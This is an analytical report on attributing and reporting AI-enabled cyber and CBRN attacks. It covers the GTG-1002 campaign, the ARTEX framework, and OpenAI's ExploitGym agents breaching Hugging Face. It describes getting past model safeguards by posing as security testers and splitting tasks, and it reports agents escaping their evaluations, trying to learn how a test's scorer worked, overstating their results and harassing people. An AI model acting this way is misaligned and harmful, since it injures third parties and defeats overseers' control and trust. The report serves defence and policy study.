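# AI-enabled cyber and CBRN attacks: attribution, liability and incident reporting

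## What AI-enabled attacks are and who is involved in one

An AI-enabled attack is a harmful act in which an AI model does part of the work. These are mostly large language models, which answer written requests with text or computer code. A fraudster can use one to draft a convincing email in a language he does not speak, and a hacker can use one to look for flaws in a company's website. Connecting a model to tools that let it run commands and read the results turns it into an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

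Cyberattackers break into computer systems to steal, spy or do damage. CBRN attackers use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. After either kind of attack, investigators have to work out who did it, a court may have to decide who pays or goes to prison, and the authorities need to hear about it in time to act. These tasks predate AI, but the use of an AI model complicates them because it involves more companies. Each company holds some of the evidence and had some control over what happened, often without knowing that an attack was under way.

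### Three kinds of event

Most people use AI models through a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's servers and the user sends requests through an account. If a person uses such a service to commit a crime, the company had a chance to refuse the request and probably has a record of it.

A person can also commit the crime with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The person needs no account with the developer, who cannot refuse requests or look them up later. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper written with AI and security companies, says that open-weight developers can see almost nothing of how their models are used once they release the weights.

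Sometimes nobody intends the harm, and an agent attacks an outsider while carrying out a legitimate task from its operator, the person or organisation that set it running. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has disclosed that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. AISI's later analysis concerned Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through a supplier they trust.

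These events are usually called misuse when a person means to do harm, and control incidents when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. A break-in that an agent carries out from start to finish is still misuse if a person ordered it, because the distinction doesn't depend on how much the agent did by itself.

Some real cases also involve tools that can use either hosted or open-weight models. ARTEX is an attack framework that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub released in July 2026, supposedly for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that companies commission to find their own weaknesses. It contains no model. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* explains that the user connects one, such as Claude or GPT through a commercial account, or one of several open models. An investigator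 who finds traces of ARTEX therefore does not yet know whether any company holds a log.

### One intrusion, seen from six places

In a hypothetical case, a man wants to extort money from a distributor of medical supplies. He rents a server, installs a free attack framework and connects it to a commercial AI model, which a cloud company hosts for the developer that trained it. He uses a stolen access key, so his usage is charged to the key's owner, a small software firm that has built a customer-service product on the same model. He gives the resulting AI agent the distributor's name and a goal. Less than three hours later, the agent has found a neglected portal for business partners and copied the customer files behind it.

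The developer knows a good deal about the model in general because it tested the model before release and trained it to refuse some requests. It may know nothing about this attack, since another company runs the servers. Many developers host their own models, though, and so fill both roles and have both kinds of information.

The model host has the best view of the attack in progress. Its systems handle the framework's instructions, the results that come back and the network address they come from, though the host may not keep all of this. Paris Peace Forum notes that companies in this position see what adversaries attempt but know much less about whether the attempt ends in a real compromise. The text alone also may not show whether the target consented, because a commissioned penetration test and an extortion can look the same. The FBI noted that the models ARTEX users favoured most showed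 no observable guardrails when the user framed the work as testing.

The host also has the wrong name on the account when an attacker uses a stolen key, which is not unusual. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks*, Amazon's security team ran decoy systems in October and early November 2026 and recorded agents searching for credentials to commercial models and using stolen keys to pay for further searches. Brokers also resell access through pools of fraudulent accounts.

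So tracing the attack leads first to the deployer, the software firm whose key the man stole. The firm sees an unusually large bill, perhaps days later. Its customer records don't help identify the attacker because his traffic never passed through its product.

Operators know who they are and what they wanted, but may have only a vague idea of what their agents did. Amazon could not verify the successes that agents reported on systems outside its decoys, and an operator who reads only the agent's summary is not in a much better position to verify them.

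The victim's logs record sign-ins, opened files and data leaving the network, and its security contractors can spot the attacker's control servers or a suspicious process on a laptop. But neither the victim nor the contractors can see the attacker's requests to the model, so they cannot establish on their own that AI was involved. Fraud victims have the same difficulty. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI confirmed AI assistance in only US$632 million of the US$8.6 billion that investment scams took in 2025, and infers that most victims cannot recognise the technology's role. That is plausible, though many of those scams may not have used AI.

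The state at first knows only what the other parties tell it, but it can end up knowing the most because police can demand the host's records and seize the attacker's server. The FBI learned which models ARTEX users prefer by examining instances that attackers controlled. Such investigations depend on somebody reporting the attack and on the server and host being within legal reach. Somebody must also notice that the attack used AI, and the Paris Peace Forum finds no agreed standard for flagging a cyber incident as AI-related.

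If the man instead runs an open-weight model on his own machine, no host or deployer is involved, and he has the only record of his instructions, if he kept one. In another case, the operator is a respectable laboratory whose agent attacked the distributor during a test. The laboratory has full logs and can identify itself, but investigators won't find a person who intended the attack.

The Paris Peace Forum argues that a defender in the middle of an intrusion rarely needs to know whether an AI model was involved, and that pooled data on this is more useful for showing how the threat is shifting. That seems right for defenders, but a court asked to make a developer pay for a particular break-in does need to know whether a model was involved in it.

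### What models can now contribute

AISI measures models' attacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and no one defending it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range with no defenders, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

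AISI spent five months on the next range, "Zero Energy", which was meant to be much harder. It imitates the network of a research company, with layered protections and no planted route in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

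These results have serious limitations, most of which AISI itself reported. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and a set-up error let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

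OpenAI had reached a similar judgement earlier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company was delaying Astra because of the hacking ability it had shown in safety testing. In September OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its own risk framework. Outside evidence supports this rating, which matters because a developer may overrate or underrate the risk of its own product. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular set models objectives against current, real-world software and hardware, and success on the easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI also regards the behaviour it saw in Zero Energy as support for the designation.

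Restrictions on hosted models delay misuse for only a limited time. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

Criminals' use of AI models has changed more slowly than the models' test scores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable at which some fifty specialists broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI incrementally. By November 2026 the FBI had linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, said it had responded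 to numerous incidents involving such frameworks. The frameworks let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but CISA said they do not change which techniques attackers use or which vulnerabilities they target.

There is less evidence on biology, and it is harder to interpret. The main thing to measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available help. The best-designed test is a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, which involved 153 novices and models from mid-2025. The researchers found no significant difference on the main endpoint between people with and without a model. However, a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models it used are now well out of date.

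AISI's own studies, by contrast, suggest that models do help novices with laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. In internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting. Both sets of findings can be right, because writing a workable plan is different from carrying out the whole procedure by hand. The trial's null result on its main endpoint also does not rule out that models help with particular steps.

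Developers' assessments are more recent. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had not crossed the second of its two chemical and biological thresholds, which covers novel weapons. This is expert judgement about a capability and does not replace repeating the laboratory trial with current models, which nobody appears to have done publicly.

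### What older rules take for granted

Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules assuming that a person uses a tool to do one harmful thing, and each part of that assumption now causes problems.

Criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended. This standard more or less covers someone who names a target and lets an AI agent choose the method, but it does not cover a laboratory whose agent attacks a third party during a test. Civil claims have a related problem, and participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI system fails or someone misuses it.

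Investigators like to have a tool they can identify. With conventional malware, they can often compare a file from the victim's machine with known samples. ARTEX's developer withdrew the framework in October 2026, but copies, local variants and a commercial edition were already in circulation. An attacker can also change the model behind the framework between intrusions, which leaves the victim with no file to compare.

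Lawsuits and reporting duties tend to start from a single event with a date, a victim and a loss. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets even small groups run several campaigns at once. One of these campaigns involved more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. Infosecurity Magazine says the attackers accessed those customers' systems, while IBTimes UK says the figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. Who has to report and who can sue depends on whether the campaign is treated as one incident, 2,250 incidents, or one incident and many near misses.

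### How cyber and CBRN attacks differ

Cyberattacks happen constantly and leave records. In 2025 the FBI received over 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, and by early November 2026 researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet. Most of the parties in the invented intrusion had at least a partial log. With so many cases, investigators can compare them, and people will notice fairly soon if a rule works badly.

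CBRN attacks are rare enough that people remember individual ones, such as the anthrax letters of 2001. They also require somebody to obtain materials, make the weapon, and transport and release it, and a language model does none of that by itself. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is getting fissile material, which advice can't supply. The model contributes earlier, in a conversation that may have taken place months before anyone was hurt and may have looked like a student's questions about laboratory technique.

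This changes where investigators can find evidence of AI use. After a cyberattack, the victim's network may show activity fast enough to suggest automation. After a biological attack, a laboratory can learn something from a sample about the organism and how it was prepared, but not whether a chatbot explained a step. If the attacker used a hosted model, investigators may find the conversation in the host's logs, as long as they request the logs before the host deletes them. If the attacker used an open-weight model, the only record may be on the attacker's own computer, if one exists at all.

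## Attributing a cyberattack carried out with an AI model

Attribution means establishing who or what is behind an attack. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the perpetrator, and the party ultimately responsible. In the invented attack on the medical-supplies distributor, these would be the rented server, the man who rented it, and whoever hired him, if anyone did. Network defenders can block the server without knowing anything else, but a prosecutor needs the man's name, and a government considering sanctions needs to know who gave the orders. Separate legal tests determine whether those orders make a state legally responsible.

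### The clues

Analysts usually start with the servers, network addresses and web domains that the attacker used. Attackers change addresses often, so Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also looks for habits in how they register domains and choose hosting companies. Malware is generally more durable evidence. Two programs that share an odd structure may have the same author, but a tool that anyone can download is weak evidence of who used it.

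Other clues come from the attackers' behaviour. Attackers who work office hours leave a daily pattern that suggests a time zone, and a pause on a public holiday can narrow the location to a country. Comments in the code or mistakes in a phishing email may reveal a native language. Unit 42 also looks for slips, such as typos in commands or a developer's nickname in a file. The choice of victims suggests a motive. A group that reads diplomats' email and never asks for money is probably not a criminal gang.

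Governments can also use intercepted communications and informants' reports. These may establish who was responsible, but governments rarely want to publish them. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung of how states accuse each other, found that only some accusations mentioned evidence and only a few gave a level of confidence.

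Attackers can plant many of these clues to frame someone else, a tactic analysts call a false flag. Even a striking match is therefore weak evidence on its own.

### From clues to a level of confidence

Unit 42 grades each source from A to F for reliability, and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. Its own monitoring data starts at A, but analysts lower the grade if the attacker may have interfered with the logs. They group related events, normally at least two, into an "activity cluster", without claiming to know who carried them out. If about six months of observation suggests a single actor is responsible for the activity, the cluster becomes a temporary threat group. The group gets a permanent name only when several reliable sources support the link and the analysts have evidence about the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

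TrendAI, another security company, tests its conclusions against rival explanations, according to its *Threat Attribution Framework*. The resulting attribution is usually given a confidence grade in words. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a scale published by the US intelligence community, says "high confidence" generally means sound reasoning, consistent high-quality reporting from multiple sources and few gaps in the intelligence. The grade describes how good the evidence is and doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage.

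An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what a clue contributes. Before examining the malware, an analyst puts the odds that group A is responsible at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She then finds a distinctive piece of code that group A has used before. She estimates that such a match would turn up in 40% of group A's intrusions and 5% of everyone else's. Dividing 40 by 5 gives a likelihood ratio of 8, which measures how strongly the match favours group A. She multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

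$$\frac{1}{4} \times 8 = \frac{2}{1}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{2}{2+1} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose that most intruders have a model write their code. Group A's new code resembles its old code less often, and other groups' code resembles it more often, because they use the same models. If the match would now turn up in 30% of group A's intrusions and 20% of everyone else's, the ratio falls to 1.5:

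$$\frac{1}{4} \times 1.5 = \frac{1.5}{4}, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1.5}{1.5+4} \approx 27\%$$

The analyst has found the same match but learned very little from it. Real analysts seldom have such figures. Even when they do, they can multiply the ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent. Russian comments in the code and activity during Moscow office hours aren't independent if one impostor arranged both.

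### What a model takes away

Evidence that attackers already use AI models in cyberattacks comes mainly from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and could see only the use of its own models, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are.

One Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware and to rewrite it until they couldn't. A defender who found one version therefore had less to compare with the next. Another operation, run by Chinese speakers who included two undergraduates, had thirteen collection agents running on a schedule, and some of its research continued while the operators were away. The timing of such activity is weak evidence of the operators' working hours. Language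 errors are even easier to remove, since a model can write a clean phishing email in most major languages.

An attacker's skill has also become a weaker clue to their identity. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that for decades investigators treated a sophisticated operation as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide, and one of its examples is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who got inside at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. He and an unrelated Russian-speaking criminal also used publicly available attack frameworks, so a defender who recognised the framework would not have known which of them, if either, was responsible.

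The choice of targets is more reliable evidence for attribution because people still make it, although automated scanning takes little effort and can obscure the pattern. The Chinese-speaking group scanned foreign governments but concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, so the scans alone would have misled investigators about where it was breaking in.

Attackers who use AI models can still be careless. A member of the ShinyHunters criminal collective, who used Claude to steal data very quickly, exposed the address of his staging server and several of his access tokens, and used recognisable nicknames.

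### What a model adds

A hosted model creates evidence that earlier hacking tools did not. The host may have the attacker's prompts, the times they were sent, and the attacker's network address, account and payment details. Prompts can list the targets and explain, in the attacker's own words, what the attacker wants from each. They can also restore some of the clues that automation removes, such as the attacker's working hours. If an agent works all night, the victim can't infer those hours from its activity, but the host can see that a person gave it instructions at nine in the morning.

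In the illustrative case, suppose the host finds that a payment card linked to group A paid for the account, and the analyst gives this a likelihood ratio of 30. With the weak code match, the odds become 45 to 4, a probability of about 92%. So the use of a model can make the technical traces almost worthless and still leave investigators better off, provided they can get the host's records and trust them.

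But the account details can belong to someone other than the attacker. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, rotating between them so that his requests blended in with their owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the billing details belonged to a victim, though the prompts still came from the attacker. The number of accounts is also not a reliable count of attackers, since one person can open many accounts and several people can share one. This limitation applies to Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

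### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) sets out the best-known attribution based on a model host's records. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software. It attributed the activity to a group it called GTG-1002, which it described as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

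Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. To get past Claude's training against harmful requests, they posed as employees of cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests.

Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It needed a person's approval before it attacked, before it used stolen credentials to go deeper into the network, and before the final theft of data. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours logging in with stolen credentials, copying account records and sorting them by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.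 Claude kept written records of each campaign, which let the operators resume after a break. Anthropic found signs that the operators later passed their access to other teams.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post under the same title, it estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Anthropic originally claimed in the post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still too fast for a person.

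The estimate of 80 to 90% appears to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this work the hardest part in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the campaign was not fully automatic, and thought it would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

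Claude also often overstated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Such errors hinder attackers, but they also make the logs less reliable as evidence. If a log records that an agent stole a password, an investigator still has to ask the victim whether the password was real.

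Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data.

#### How Anthropic reached its attribution

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group, but neither the post nor the full report gave the technical evidence for this. Klein later described some of it to CyberScoop. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what he would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. The usage logs showed activity mostly from nine to six, none at weekends, and an apparent pause during a Chinese holiday.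 Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

These clues differ a good deal in strength. Several countries share China's time zone, and criminals can keep office hours too. The holiday narrows the list of suspects, though an impostor could also observe it. An interest in technology companies and foreign governments fits Chinese intelligence, but also other intelligence services. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence if the servers were exclusive to one group rather than rented from the same company, but Anthropic has not published the details. None of Klein's clues depends on the style of the malware, which would have helped little because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools.

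#### The complaint that nobody could check

Many security researchers objected to how little Anthropic published. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, noted that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* made the same complaint and added that the report contained no hint about attribution. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had accelerated.

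Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. This answers part of the complaint, because the recipients could look for the same intruders on their own networks, and publishing indicators can warn the attackers. But nobody could use a list of server addresses to test the claim about the Chinese state unless Anthropic also explained how it had connected the servers to earlier operations. The public still had to trust the word of Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used and promotes it for cyber defence.

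Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. Later cases make the choice look less strange. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report also used Claude, and Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation: malicious users want the best models, and hosted services are the easiest way to get them.

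In 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders more evidence to examine. It published indicators of compromise for several groups, and WDBO, an American news outlet, reported that it also included snippets of malicious code and prompts. Microsoft had separately described the Russian-speaking group's method, attacking hotel guests through their WiFi, in July 2026. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but it does not independently confirm that particular Claude accounts belonged to the attackers, because only Anthropic has the account records.

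### The missing shared evidence

The Paris Peace Forum regards this as part of a wider problem. Governments and AI companies have put most of their effort into testing what models can do before release, and much less into documenting what attackers do with them. The Forum calls the result an "evidence gap on actual misuse" and considers it more consequential for governance than gaps in knowledge about capability.

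The Forum argues that pooling what AI companies and security firms each see would not be enough, because they record events in different formats, on different timescales, and under different legal and secrecy rules. Even a combined record might not show whether AI made a phishing campaign more successful or only helped write it.

Broad statistics are also hard to interpret because there is no agreed test for what counts as AI-enabled. The Forum cites an industry estimate that AI-enabled operations by attackers rose by about 89% in 2025, but some of that rise may reflect companies looking harder for AI or classifying cases differently. Interpol, the international police organisation, warns in a contribution to the white paper that AI may be only one factor in a larger criminal scheme, which makes trends hard to compare between countries.

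The Forum's remedy is an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, which it planned to launch in November 2026. The index would combine what AI companies, security firms and public agencies already publish or choose to contribute, and each would keep control of its own data. It could show how attackers' methods are changing, but it would do little to help anyone check a claim like the one about GTG-1002, because a company could still withhold the decisive logs.

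Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, propose a stronger measure for the United States: an independent AI Security Review Board with full-time expert members, the power to demand evidence and a duty to publish its findings. They argue that Anthropic caught GTG-1002 only because the group used its platform, and that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a similar body that investigated major incidents from 2022 until the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025, had no subpoena power.

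Such a board could inspect a host's logs and say publicly whether they supported an attribution, without releasing the logs. This seems the most direct answer to the complaint about GTG-1002. The board would still depend on the host having kept the records, and some of the intelligence behind an attribution would probably remain secret.

Police can already compel a company to hand over records in a particular case. Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods, which combine platform records, server logs, financial trails and legal process, are good enough for single incidents but too slow for many. They propose a faster way to trace an agent to an account, but it depends on the host keeping logs. It could also help when nobody instructed the agent to attack.

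### When the attacker runs an open-weight model

Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run open-weight models for paying customers, so their records can serve the same purpose as Anthropic's. No such records exist when attackers run the model on machines they control. If they rent the machine, the cloud company may still know who paid for it and when it was running, but it would not normally see what the customer asked the model to do.

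Investigators are left with older kinds of evidence, some of which AI has weakened. They can examine the victim's logs, trace the servers that received the stolen data, study the choice of targets and wait for the attackers to make a mistake. A ransom payment, an attempt to sell the data or an informant may also identify someone involved. In the illustrative calculation, an analyst who has only the generated code stays at 27% until some of this evidence turns up.

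Seizing the attacker's machine can give investigators much more evidence, because agents often leave written records. Claude documented GTG-1002's campaigns in detail, and the group that included the Chinese undergraduates saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. An agent built on an open-weight model can keep the same kind of files. If the files are intact, police may learn more about the operation than they would from a traditional hacker's computer. But they first have to identify and reach the machine, which is difficult if it is in a country that won't cooperate.

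The Paris Peace Forum reports that malicious activity is moving towards open-weight models, so AI companies can see a smaller share of it. Public case studies will therefore tend to overrepresent attackers who used a hosted service, particularly one with an active investigations team. Egan and Nie expect most AI-enabled attacks to be less visible than GTG-1002. If they are right, a fall in the number of cases that AI companies report could mean that attackers have moved elsewhere rather than that there are fewer attacks.

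## Tracing an autonomous agent to the account that runs it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had already shut the intruder out, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. At the time, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI was running the agents responsible.

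### What each company knew

An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It concluded that an agent framework, apparently built on a security-research tool, was behind them. But it could not tell which model the framework used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model.

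Much of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's network. The agents had worked from a compromised server elsewhere, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators matched these actions to Hugging Face's platform logs.

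OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. It had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws, and agents in those tests had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

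On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The server name alone could have meant that OpenAI was another victim, but together with the matching credentials and storage account, it left little doubt that the intruder was OpenAI's agents.

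On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its connection to the attack on Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face had learned only that week who was responsible. Until then, the company had good reason to treat the attack as a crime by an unknown hacker. After the discovery, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

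OpenAI could have realised sooner that something was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for example, its responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. But even a more alert company would have needed a way to connect unusual activity in its own logs with a break-in elsewhere.

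The evidence on the victim's own servers also could not fully show what the agents were doing or why. Hugging Face reasonably inferred that "the agent" was trying to cheat by stealing the test solutions, partly because the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined some 1,300 transcripts with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and were less interested in the answers.

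Schneier, a security technologist, thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A week of not knowing who was attacking could be dangerous in such a case.

### The agent attribution problem

Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face case to illustrate what they call agent attribution, which means finding the operator responsible for deploying an AI agent from something the agent has visibly done. They focus on agents that use hosted models. The victim sees the agent's actions and the host sees the requests and the account, so neither alone can link the actions to the account. The host may have a complete record of the attack but no way to pick it out from millions of other sessions.

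Human hackers are hard to trace for much the same reasons. Agents make the problem more pressing because one operator can run many of them at once and may not know that anything is wrong. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent told to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-inducing messages work and ends up harassing people. The recipients know about the harassment, and the company running the agent would presumably stop it if it knew. In a case like this, finding the account quickly may be enough to end the harm without a prosecution.

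### How the tracing protocol works

They propose placing a distinctive mark where the agent will encounter it, then searching the host's logs for that mark. They call these marks canaries, a term security teams already use for planted bait.

Suppose the agent in the invented attack on the medical-supplies distributor is still copying files. The distributor reports it to a body that hosts have agreed to deal with, such as a police cyber unit. The unit works out which folder the agent is likely to read next and adds a file with an unusual random name to it. It then records the time the agent opens the folder, say 14:03, and allows a minute on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.

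The unit doesn't know which model the agent uses, so it sends the file name and the time window to every participating host. Each host searches the text that entered its models during those two minutes. A host that finds the name can look up the session and the account. It can then warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account, and give the customer's details to the police if they have the legal authority to demand them. Because the hosts do the searching, the police never see anyone else's conversations.

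Investigators can most easily get a signal to an agent that accepts incoming messages. If a scam agent is talking to a victim by phone or chat, they can take over the victim's side of the conversation and say something distinctive. If the agent chooses its own targets, they have to guess where it will go. An agent working through a company's staff directory is easier to predict than one attacking hospitals in no particular order. If investigators guess wrong, the agent never reads the signal, but no one else is implicated.

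The method would have been awkward to use at Hugging Face, because the company had expelled the agents before it went public and could no longer feed them anything. However, Chocron and colleagues also count any long piece of text the agent read as a usable signal, provided nobody else's session contained it at the time. This suggests that Hugging Face could have sent hosts the name of an obscure internal file that the agents had opened. That could have worked only if OpenAI searched the logs of its own research systems as well as its customers' logs.

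### Exact words and meanings

A random file name or reference number is a lexical signal, meaning that the host searches for an exact string of characters. This search takes little computation and is very precise, but an operator who expects it can easily defeat it. The operator can use a program to rewrite everything the agent reads before it reaches the model, and the string will disappear even if the program never identifies it as a trap. Ordinary processing can also destroy the string, for example when software transcribes a phone call or summarises a long page.

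Chocron and colleagues propose semantic signals for tracing operators who are trying to hide. Each signal is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure, which the host detects with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise that property. On a phone call, the signals might be that the caller sounds anxious and keeps returning to a particular subject. Many callers sound anxious, so a single property isn't enough to identify a session. Investigators instead secretly choose a few properties from a long list and look for the combination.

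The properties used to trace an agent should be ones it needs for its job. A scam agent has to know that its victim is anxious to exploit that anxiety, and an agent breaking into a website has to know what each page is for. These properties survive if the operator's program rewords the text, and stripping them out leaves the agent with worse information. They should also be ordinary, so that they don't look planted, and about equally common, so that the operator can't remove a few rare ones without much loss.

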